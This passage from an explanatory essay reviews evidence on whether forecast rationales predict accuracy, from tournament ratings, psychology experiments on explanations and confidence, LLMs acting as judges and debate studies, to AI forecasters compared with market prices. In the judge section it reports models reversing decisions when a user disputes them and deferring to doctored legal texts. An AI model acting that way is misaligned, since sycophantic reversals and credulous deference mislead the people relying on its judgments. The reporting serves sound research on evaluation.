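The same researchers then applied the composite, without refitting it, to a newer experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasters there gave ranges for numerical quantities instead of probabilities of events, and later rated how much one another's rationales helped them revise their own forecasts. Across 42,809 rationales, these ratings correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly above the composite's 0.16. For the accuracy of forecasters, the composite had the higher correlation, 0.46 compared with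 0.33 for the ratings.

So people do have some ability to judge rationales. Raters in the new experiment still favored long texts (the correlation with length was 0.53), but their ratings were almost three times as closely related to accuracy as those in the tournament.

Several differences could explain the improvement. Asking whether a rationale would help a reader revise a forecast may be a better question than asking whether it follows a checklist. On a numerical question, a rationale that quotes the latest figure is also obviously useful. And the new experiment measured accuracy by rank, so a disastrous forecast counted for no more than last place. In the tournament, a few very large misses could dominate the results, and raters who overlooked extreme confidence were unlikely to spot them. Nobody has had the same people rate the same rationales under both instructions, which would separate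 these explanations.

The data also cover only 24 questions, all of which resolved in the summer of 2025. Thousands of forecasts on one question share a single outcome, so the 42,809 rationales provide much less independent evidence than they would if each had its own outcome. The difference between 0.19 and 0.16 could easily reverse with other questions. The difference between 0.07 and 0.19 is harder to dismiss, and it is reasonable to guess that average human ratings in an unfamiliar setting fall somewhere in that range.

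### Tradecraft standards

Intelligence agencies have rated written reasoning for years. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, the US Director of National Intelligence issued standards for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must, among other things, describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives.

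Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, point out that this system rests on three assumptions: that raters can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. In two experiments, they found practical obstacles to consistent ratings. In a related study, *Better together*, 15 people rated the reasoning in 64 analyses with a rubric based on the standards. The study concluded that reliable ratings require a group, which fits the low agreement between single raters in the tournament.

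Both studies tested consistency but did not settle the link with accuracy. The closest evidence on that link comes from the tournament's own checklist, which overlaps with the directive. The checklist's ratings reached a validity of only 0.07. Even if the directive's validity is also low, it could still be useful for other purposes, such as showing a policymaker which claims are assumptions.

In an experiment in the tournament's last year, the organizers told some forecasters that they would be judged on how well their rationales followed the checklist, not on accuracy. In the 2022 study, Karvetski and colleagues estimate that this added about 21 words to each rationale, a large increase given that untrained forecasters working alone averaged 32. But it improved accuracy by only 0.04 on a standardized scale, less than half the effect of training.

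Training could also change forecasters' writing without visibly changing their accuracy. For the 2026 study, the researchers compared 214 new forecasters, randomly chosen by the project for probability training, with 199 who had none. The trained group's rationales contained more statistical reasoning, more facts and more of the recommended methods, as intended. But the two groups were almost equally accurate across three seasons. With about 200 people in each group, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, and the tournament's larger analyses did find one. Even so, an evaluator who sees a system's memos improve should not assume its forecasts have improved as much.

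### Bad rationales are more informative than good ones

The relation between composite score and accuracy was strongest among the lowest-scoring rationales, which a single correlation doesn't show. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the 55,463 forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Forecasts in the lowest group did worse than the crowd by an average of 0.13. In the third-lowest group the shortfall was only 0.04, and accuracy improved very little in the groups above it. The table shows how much accuracy rose from the lowest to the highest group within each third of the rationales. The first two rows are in Brier points and the last two are in ranks, from 0 for the least accurate forecaster on a question to 1 for the most accurate.

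| Rationales sorted by | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, tournament | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Human ratings, tournament | 0.05 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Composite, 2025 experiment | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Human ratings, 2025 experiment | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In the tournament, an average human reader's judgment that one rationale was among the best and another was middling gave essentially no information about which forecast was better. Only the helpfulness ratings in the 2025 experiment still separated good rationales from the best ones, and even those ratings were mostly useful for identifying the weakest.

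A likely explanation for this pattern is that a forecaster can lose much more against a good crowd than they can gain. The earlier arithmetic about rare errors can't explain the pattern, because all nine groups are the same size. If the crowd's probability c is exactly right, a forecast of p has an expected accuracy of −(p − c)². The lowest group's −0.13 corresponds to a forecast 36 percentage points from such a crowd's, and −0.04 to one 20 points away. If the crowd is instead 10 points off and the forecaster knows the true chance, the expected gain is only 0.01. So a terrible rationale can accompany a large loss, but even an excellent one can accompany only a small gain unless the crowd is badly wrong.

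If this is right, the same asymmetry should appear wherever the baseline is good, including in heavily traded prediction markets. At the Value Investors Club, the best-rated ideas stood out instead. This may be partly because the club's admissions were strict, and partly because a share can triple in price but can't lose more than 100%, so returns varied more at the top.

The asymmetry weakens when the results cover whole seasons. Accuracy again rose most with the composite in the bottom third of forecasters, by 0.24 standardized points, but it also rose by 0.12 in the middle third and 0.08 in the top third. Careful reasoning could show up as a small advantage once luck averages out.

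One of the sixty patterns was an error in turning the rationale into a number, such as calling an event unlikely and then giving it a high probability. The researchers dropped it because it appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, so these findings don't cover such outright blunders. The bad rationales in the lowest group were more often overconfident, one-sided or oversimplified.

### Rationales and track records

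An evaluator may have information about the forecaster besides the rationales, such as past accuracy. For 990 forecasters with enough data in two consecutive seasons, accuracy in one season had an average correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the next. The correlation for the composite, based on rationales from the later season, was 0.55. Past accuracy therefore explained 49% of the variation, and the composite explained 30%. Two measures of behavior did about as well as the composite: how much people changed their forecasts when they updated (0.57, with smaller changes better) and how often they forecast (0.52).

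These figures somewhat overstate how closely all the measures track accuracy. To handle people who answered few questions, the researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they had attempted, so the correlations may partly reflect participation.

For single forecasts the order changed, and the composite for the rationale in question (0.16) was slightly ahead of the forecaster's past accuracy (0.13). A rationale concerns the specific question rather than the forecaster's general ability, so it can add something even when the evaluator knows the forecaster's record, and it is all she has when the forecaster is new.

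The researchers then tried to use this information to improve a crowd forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question, kept the ten or twenty that ranked highest on some measure, and compared their average or median with that of all thirty. The crowd forecast improved most clearly when they chose people with good records or people whose rationales were good on average. Choosing individual forecasts by their own rationales helped little, especially with the median.

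The asymmetry explains this result, which looks odd next to the 0.16. Ranking by rationale mostly removes bad forecasts, and most of those already have little effect on a median, which doesn't depend on how far out an extreme forecast is. An evaluator who starts from a crowd median or a market price has much of the same benefit before she reads the memo.

### How far the results carry over

The comparison between 0.23 for the composite and 0.07 for human raters was not quite fair, because GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability and the human raters saw only the text. Several patterns depend on that probability. In the composite for single forecasts, agreement between the probability and the text had the largest positive weight, and extreme confidence had the largest negative weight. Oddly, calling an outcome inevitable or impossible counted in a forecast's favor.

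The accuracy measure is calculated from the forecast probability, so some of the composite's success may come from recognizing risky probabilities rather than judging reasons. The results held when the researchers changed the language model, the prompt, the crowd benchmark and the statistical method. Another useful check would be to predict accuracy from the forecast and the crowd's probability alone, then see how much the text adds. Until someone does this, 0.19 is better treated as a generous estimate of what the reasoning contributes.

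The forecasters also ranged from beginners to superforecasters, and people who differ a lot are easier to rank. If an agency's analysts varied only half as much in their composite scores, then under the standard correction for a narrower range, the correlation for forecasters would fall from 0.51 to about 0.28, and the correlation for single forecasts from 0.19 to about 0.10. The real drop could be larger, because professional hiring and editing remove the weak rationales that carried most of the information.

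GPT-4o may also have known how the tournament's questions turned out, since they closed years before its training. The 2025 experiment largely addresses this concern, because its questions resolved after the model's training data ended and the composite did almost as well on them.

The scoring was less robust. GPT-4o gave sensible results when it scored all sixty patterns together, but when it scored them one at a time, it found a clear mismatch between forecast and rationale in 497 of 500 cases. Anyone who uses a language model to check whether a single memo is consistent with its forecast should first measure how often the model finds a mismatch across many memos.

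These studies also don't test whether an argument holds together step by step. *FORECAST2023* (Górska, Lawrence and Reed, 2024) maps 205 rationales from the 2019 tournament, marking which statements support or oppose which others. It found 968 links of support and only 74 of conflict, so forecasters rarely argued against themselves. Trained analysts agreed well on these maps, and better than the tournament's raters agreed on how useful rationales were. But according to Górska and colleagues, nobody had studied as of 2024 whether the structure of an argument predicts the accuracy of its forecast.

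The main limitation in applying these studies to the ceasefire memo is that people wrote all of the rationales, and half of those in the main sample had 35 words or fewer. In a text that short, a base rate or a counterargument is informative because most writers leave it out. Only 19% of the rationales contained any statistical reasoning. A capable AI system can include both in every memo, whether or not they influenced its forecast, which would make them uninformative. Length would also be uninformative, since the system can write four pages as easily as one paragraph.

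The warning signs could remain more useful. An AI memo can still be overconfident or give a number that its own evidence doesn't support, and those patterns had the largest weights for human forecasts. One could test whether they predict the accuracy of AI forecasts using data such as those from *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents left full reasoning traces on 1,417 questions.

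## Experiments on readers of explanations

The raters in the forecasting tournament gave high marks to long rationales, although length had almost no relation to accuracy. We can't tell why from their ratings alone, because long rationales also differ from short ones in other ways. To separate these causes by experiment, a researcher can present the same evidence in a different order, or attach an explanation to only some answers, and measure how much readers' confidence changes.

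### More information and more confidence

For *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, to read about the life of a real young man. The case came in four parts: a few lines of background, his childhood, his years at school and college, and his life since then. After each part, the readers answered the same 25 questions about his behavior and attitudes. Each question had five possible answers, so a random guess had a 20% chance of being right.

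| Parts read | Answers that were right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One | 26% | 33% |
| Two | 23% | 39% |
| Three | 28% | 46% |
| All four | 28% | 53% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 7 points to 25. Paul Slovic, another psychologist, found the same pattern among eight horse-racing handicappers. They predicted 40 races using the 5, then 10, 20 and 40 facts they considered most useful. Their average accuracy stayed the same, but all eight became steadily more confident.

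Extra information sometimes helps, but *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy did. In one of them, described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), college football experts predicted games without knowing which schools were playing. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use additional information. A reader might combine the first few facts in a memo fairly well and make little use of the next twenty, but still feel better informed after each one.

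Some information makes predictions worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) reports a betting experiment with real money in which sports fans earned less if they knew the teams' names, yet believed that the names helped. The names probably drew the fans' attention away from the teams' records and toward their reputations.

The effect also depends on the task. When people give a range for an uncertain quantity instead of choosing an answer, more information can reduce overconfidence, because their estimates improve and they widen their ranges.

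### Stories, strength and weight

Coherence can change a judgment even when the amount of information stays the same. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie showed this in a 1988 experiment in which mock jurors considered the evidence from a murder trial. Each side's evidence followed either the order of events, like a story, or the order in which witnesses had testified. When the prosecution's evidence was in story order and the defense's was in witness order, 78% of the jurors voted guilty. When the orders were reversed, 31% did. When both sides used the same order, about 60% did.

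Every version of the trial contained the same facts. A forecast memo resembles the lopsided versions because it arranges the evidence for one outcome into a story and leaves the evidence for the other scattered or absent.

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed a more general account of overconfidence. They distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who hardly knows the candidate has high strength and low weight. Griffin and Tversky argued that people respond too much to strength and too little to weight.

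They tested this on 35 students with a coin that lands on one side three times in five when spun. The students saw the results of some spins and estimated the probability that the coin favored heads. Each head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins both have a difference of five, so both give odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and a probability of 88%. The students' median estimate was 92.5% for the first sample and 60% for the second.

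The same habit therefore produced slight overconfidence in one case and severe underconfidence in the other. An evaluator could make both errors about the same ceasefire forecast. A memo with a clear thesis and a dramatic reading of recent events has high strength, but its weight may be low. The system's record might show a small advantage over the market across several hundred questions, which is evidence of low strength and high weight, so she will tend to give it too little credit.

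*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report to the US Air Force, includes an early draft of the paper, which describes a similar contrast with real events. A group of 111 students gave probabilities for twelve events in the next two weeks, such as whether a football team would win or tie its next two games. Their confidence averaged 77%, but they were right 62% of the time. Another 60 students predicted which statements they would choose in an opinion poll later in the semester. Their confidence averaged 81%, and they were right 87% of the time. Griffin and Tversky's explanation is that people have much more evidence about themselves than about the outside world, but their confidence doesn't reflect the difference.

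Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1992), the final report on the same research, describes confidence as following the balance of arguments for and against a hypothesis. A memo with six arguments for a ceasefire and one against it will shift that balance even if all seven are weak. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) showed in laboratory markets that the distinction between strength and weight affects prices and traders' wealth as well as their confidence.

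A feeling of expertise adds to the problem. In another experiment in Tversky's 1990 report, people who considered themselves experts in either football or politics, but not both, predicted 40 events, then ranked bets on their predictions against lotteries with the same stated chance of winning. They preferred to bet on predictions in their own field, although these won only about 60% of the time and the lotteries would have won about 70%. This cost them about 15% of their expected earnings. Reading a well-documented memo for ten minutes could give someone a similar feeling of expertise.

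The draft mentions a possible remedy in a footnote. Overconfidence shrinks greatly or disappears when people estimate how many of their answers are right overall, rather than their confidence in each one. An evaluator may therefore be less overconfident if she estimates how many of 100 similar memos came with correct forecasts.

### How an explanation makes an outcome seem likelier

Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then thought its imagined result more likely than the other group did. Derek Koehler reviewed experiments like this one in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that explaining or imagining a possibility generally makes people more confident that it is true.

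According to Koehler, people who explain an outcome temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. While they do so, they interpret the evidence in light of that outcome and neglect the alternatives. In terms of the likelihood ratio, they estimate the numerator without estimating the denominator. Suppose that both governments in the ceasefire talks are short of money, and that the same was true of both sides in 80% of past talks that led to a ceasefire and 75% of those that failed. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.07. A reader who asks only how well a ceasefire would fit the facts will overlook the 75%.

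Most of these experiments asked people to produce an explanation or a scenario, whereas the evaluator reads one. Even reading a question may be enough to produce the effect. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) proposed that people overestimate how likely an outcome is when a question merely states it along with a condition, such as how likely oil is to rise above $85 a barrel if Iran stops supplying crude. Nobody asks for an explanation, but the stated outcome may bring to mind reasons that connect it to the condition. The features of an explanation also matter. Tešić and Hahn note that simpler explanations are among those people find more believable, which would favor a memo with one main cause over one with five.

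Belief can also outlast the evidence that produced it. Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross (1980) gave students two case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. The students kept believing in the relationship even after the researchers told them the cases were fictitious, especially if they had written an explanation for it. If an evaluator learns that the prisoner release in the ceasefire memo never happened, she may find it hard to return to the market's 40%, because the memo's account of why the two sides want peace will still seem plausible.

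### Considering the opposite

In earlier research, students with firm views for or against the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. The students judged the study that agreed with them to be better conducted, and came away with more extreme views. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston used the same design in *Considering the Opposite* (1984) to test a way of correcting this bias.

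Lord and colleagues told one group of students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. These students were as biased as those who received no such instruction. The researchers told another group to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This largely removed the bias.

In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff similarly found that people became better calibrated when they wrote down reasons against the answers they had chosen. Writing down reasons in favor made no difference, presumably because people think of those anyway.

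A reader applying this procedure to the ceasefire memo would imagine that the same sources and the same quality of reasoning supported a forecast of continued war, and ask whether they would seem just as convincing. Applying equal standards to both sides doesn't supply the missing facts, and the death penalty experiment did not test whether the students' conclusions became more accurate. But where forecasts barely beat chance, a reader who recognizes that both cases are about equally good would move back toward the baseline, which is usually an improvement.

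Asking people to consider alternatives can backfire if they have to list too many. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people to list either two or ten ways in which a historical conflict could have ended differently. Those asked for ten found it difficult, and apparently took this as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable. A language model can easily supply ten reasons against a forecast, but the reader then also has to judge how much those reasons are worth.

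### Explanations and citations from AI systems

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read questions along with a language model's answers and explanations, then estimate the probability that each answer was right. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did.

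The researchers then varied the explanations' wording and length. People trusted longer explanations more, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the wording expressed doubt where the model's internal probability was low, readers' estimates moved closer to the truth. So the explanations could be informative if someone first matched their tone to a measure of reliability.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without explanations in an experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had reported in 2021 that explanations from older AI systems also made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was right. If an explanation increases trust equally in right and wrong answers, it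 makes readers more confident without making them more accurate.

Kim's participants relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained an inconsistency or when the answer came with sources. The first result resembles the finding that bad rationales are more informative than good ones. The second suggests that readers can benefit from sources they are able to use.

The mere presence of sources is a much poorer guide. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), researchers showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others picked at random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, possibly because checking revealed problems or because people who were already suspicious were more likely to check.

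Wrong explanations can be especially damaging when they replace the underlying evidence. In an experiment with 80 online workers, Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) compared language models with search engines as aids for checking factual claims. Workers who read a model's explanation were faster than those who used a search engine and about equally accurate overall, but they relied too heavily on the explanation when it was wrong. The researchers then had the model argue both for and against each claim. Reading both sides reduced this overreliance but was no better than using the search engine.

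All of these experiments used questions with known answers, so a skeptical participant could in principle have found the mistake, whereas the argument for a wrong forecast often contains no mistake to find.

### Forecasting with an assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger, Peter Park and colleagues had 991 people forecast numerical quantities while consulting an AI assistant. One group used a version of GPT-4 instructed to follow superforecasters' practices. Another used the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

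People who used the GPT-4 assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group, depending on the assistant. One question had extreme results, and without it the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the deliberately poor one. The researchers made this second comparison only after seeing the data, so it is weak evidence that better reasoning helped.

The assistant told to reason badly may have succeeded for several reasons. Both assistants could supply background facts and a plausible starting number, which may have been most of what people needed. The instructions may not have made its forecasts very bad, since even a careless forecast of next month's stock index usually starts from the current level. Or people may have used the facts and ignored the poor advice. The experiment can't separate these explanations because each assistant gave people facts, numbers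 and reasoning together. A more direct test would give everyone the same numerical forecast and vary only the reasons.

Still, the result is a reason not to judge an assistant's usefulness by the quality of its reasoning. A reader who rejected the poor assistant for neglecting base rates would, on average, have given up a real gain in accuracy over the control group.

### Language models as judges

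Because reading thousands of rationales is expensive, developers often use language models to grade them. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether models acting as judges respond to the merits of a case or to the skill of the advocate. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each appeal. Models in 20 configurations then decided the appeals after reading one argument from each side.

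Stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge. The advocates argued either side at random, so each would have won about half the time if skill made no difference. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of cases.

Being moved by an argument can be reasonable, because a good advocate may raise a legal point that the judge would have missed. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments lawyers made in the real case. The summary helped slightly in all eight comparisons where a model that had it argued against the same model without it. Legal content therefore seems to matter, but most of the difference between advocates remained.

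Other results are harder to defend. Reversing the order in which a judge read the two parties and their arguments changed the decision in 11% to 58% of trials. The highest figure was for GPT-5-nano, a small model, set to minimal reasoning. It had seemed to be among the judges least influenced by advocates' skill, but when it first decided a case alone and then read one argument for the opposite result, it switched sides 82% of the time. It probably seemed independent because it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones.

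Larger models usually reversed their decisions less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its decision in 11% of cases when it read only an argument for the other side, but in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision. When a developer disputes a model's grade of a memo, the model's response may therefore mainly show how readily it gives in to users.

Agreement between human judges was no stronger. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of them. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments lowest, but neither graduate did.

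Language models, like people, can be swayed by length. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took answers that contained lists and padded them by repeating the items in different words. Two of the three models they tested preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. These models are now old, and the later legal experiment found more mixed results. Four configurations of Qwen, a Chinese model family, chose the side that made more separate arguments 55% to 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro favored the side that made fewer. An evaluator should therefore measure her own judge's preference rather than assume it rewards length.

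Cited sources can also mislead readers. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Chen and colleagues found that adding fabricated references to an answer could sway both human and model judges. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues used 1,127 multiple-choice questions about European Union law to test deference to documents. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 62.6% correctly from memory and 92.5% with the relevant legal texts. The researchers then changed details such as dates and jurisdictions so that the texts supported a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 13.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, even though the instructions allowed the model to disregard misleading material.

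On medical questions, the same model's score fell less, from 86.4% with good material to 54.8% with misleading material. Molfetta and colleagues suggest that models have absorbed more medical knowledge and so depend less on the text they are given. If that is right, a model judging a forecast about a little-known conflict would be especially easy to mislead, because it would have few facts to check the memo against. The models in this experiment answered questions rather than graded arguments, but a judge of memos also has to decide whether an official-looking source is genuine and relevant.

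Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered AI systems in a qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal, which required them to write a legal judgment. A language model's grades often differed from the official committee's, which gives reason for caution about using models as judges. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that self-justifying reasoning traces made a small model worse at judging whether answers followed instructions, but rarely misled a more capable one.

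### Hearing both sides

Experiments on debate give more reason to be hopeful about persuasion. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about long stories they could not read. Two language models with access to the story each argued for a different answer, one of them correct. The models could quote passages, and software marked which quotations appeared in the text.

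Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading the debates, compared with 60% without them. Model judges were right 76% of the time with the debates and 48% without. Making the debaters more persuasive also helped people find the truth. In a similar experiment with human debaters, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

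Debate works here because the debater with the right answer can usually find a passage that supports it, and can expose a misleading quotation by supplying the sentence that follows. Greater skill helps the honest debater more than the dishonest one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that model judges always did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for either answer. But debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and the results were mixed on other tasks.

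The appeals that Suttle and Lillis used are closer to forecasts, because no passage could settle a question on which senior judges had disagreed. The judges in their study also heard both sides, but this did not cancel the effect of skill, since a more skillful advocate won more often whichever side it argued.

The right answer to a forecasting question doesn't exist yet when the evaluator has to choose a number. A debate about the ceasefire could still establish whether prisoners went home, whether the cited documents are real, and which signs of continued war the memo left out. That would solve much of the problem of selected evidence, but it would not make the evidence more informative.

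Suppose a debate brings out ten independent signs, seven pointing to a ceasefire and three against. If each favorable sign appears before 60% of ceasefires and 20% of failed talks, the combined likelihood ratio is 3⁷ × 0.5³, or about 273, and a market forecast of 40% should rise to over 99%. If the percentages are instead 55% and 50%, which is more realistic where forecasts barely beat chance, the ratio is 1.1⁷ × 0.9³, or about 1.42, and the forecast should rise only to about 49%. Both debates would have the same seven-to-three score and could be equally thorough, so a judge without records of past talks could not tell which one she had heard.

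## AI forecasts and trades: does more reasoning help?

The most accurate AI forecasting systems search the web and write out a lot of reasoning before they give a number. If the reasoning makes them accurate, an evaluator has some grounds for giving weight to a well-reasoned memo from one of them. Researchers can test this more cleanly on models than on people, because they can give a model the same evidence twice and change only how much it reasons.

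### Parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's running test of AI forecasters, has two types of question. Dataset questions are generated by applying a template to a data series, such as whether a share price will have risen by a certain date. Market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

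The top system came from Cassi AI. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyzes their reasoning and produces a final forecast. If this system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is between 14% and 16%. Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the case for equal accuracy is weaker for the xAI and Google DeepMind submissions.

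AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 submissions ranked above them in the early results the institute published in July. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first time an AI system had done so. The institute considers market questions the better test in some ways, because they often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and working out base rates.

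The human baseline dates from 2024, when superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions. The institute therefore has to estimate how well they would have done on questions they never saw, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It has announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

The sharpest criticism comes from *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so is not a neutral party. Still, some of its objections are hard to dismiss. The 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their numbers. Judging by the earlier tournaments, this probably made them somewhat less accurate. Good Judgment also objects that some market questions are about data series, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July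 on record. If so, the systems' success on them is weaker evidence of how well they forecast new geopolitical situations.

The company also cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. A system could match superforecasters on market questions just by repeating the market price, if that price is an accurate one.

### Systems that see the price

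An evaluator who already has a market price of 40 cents for a ceasefire needs to know whether an AI system can improve on it. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared several leading systems with a baseline that uses no AI and simply repeats the price on market questions and gives the base rate on dataset questions. The test used 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, half of each type, and all the systems saw the market price. The scores below use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50.

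| | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price or base rate | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| Murphy's system | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Cassi | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |

Two other systems, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, answered only half of the questions, and neither was significantly better than the baseline overall.

Murphy's own system was the only one that significantly beat the baseline overall, and it did so because of the dataset questions, where the baseline is crude. Its 2.3-point advantage over the market price could be due to chance. All of that advantage came from the November questions, and on the October ones the system did very slightly worse than the price. The price's ordinary Brier score was about 0.034 and the system's was about 0.026. The price's error was already small, and 200 questions are too few to tell whether the system reduced it.

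The same experiments suggest that reasoning can lead a model from a good price to a worse forecast. Murphy ran three models as ordinary agents that saw the price, searched the web and gave a forecast. They scored 78.9, 79.1 and 80.4 on the market questions, all below the 81.5 they would have scored by copying the price, though luck may explain part of the gap. Murphy's system adds a running summary of the evidence for and against, with a probability that the model updates at each step. The summary added 5.3 and 4.1 points for two Gemini models but did not help GPT-5.4. With it, the Gemini models' repeated forecasts on the same question varied about a third as much, so part of the gain may come from steadier forecasts rather than better insight.

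In preliminary tests, Murphy also had a model read the reasoning from all the repeated runs and choose a final number. This did worse than simply averaging the runs' numbers. Cassi's system includes a similar step, so the result may not hold for every design.

Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system forecast about as well as the market, and it cited market-based trackers as a main input in its rationales. The company says that superforecasters did better, and that they gave the September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance beforehand, when the market was in the low 90s. But for a single event that happens, a forecast of 100% improves on one of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score. The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions.

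Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, found much the same with older models. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, gives every model the same news articles and Kalshi prices. On 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sports, the best of 23 models had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. A bettor who staked a dollar on each contract according to any of the 23 models' forecasts would have lost money, getting back 80 to 98 cents on average, depending on the model. Several leading models were more accurate than the market price when an event was still far off, but the price became more accurate than the models as the event approached.

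### A structured system that beat the market

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) report stronger results in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*. They object that most AI forecasters discuss the evidence in prose and then give a probability without showing how the evidence leads to it. Their system, AuditForecast, has to calculate the probability where it can.

Suppose a share costs $100 and the question is whether it will be above $105 in a month. The system looks up how much the price tends to move, say 30% a year, or about 8.7% a month. If the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve with no trend, the chance of ending above $105 is about 29%. The system then looks for news that the formula leaves out, checks that the items don't overlap, and gives each one a likelihood ratio. A favorable item with a ratio of 1.25 raises the odds from 0.40 to 0.50, which brings the forecast to about 33%.

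Cao and colleagues tested the structured system on 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026. With GPT-5.4, the system had a Brier score of 0.123 on Polymarket questions and 0.087 on Kalshi questions, compared with 0.149 and 0.106 for the market prices. GPT-5.4 searching and reasoning in the usual way scored 0.134 and 0.103. With two smaller models, the system beat Polymarket's prices but not Kalshi's.

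The advantage depends heavily on the subject. On Polymarket's stock questions, the system scored 0.095 and the price 0.127, but on sports they nearly tied, at 0.252 and 0.254. For questions about the range of a stock's price, over 90% of the starting probabilities came from a formula like the one above, which has no counterpart for questions such as those about a ceasefire. A common input to the formula was the volatility implied by option prices, so part of the system's edge may come from applying one market's prices to another.

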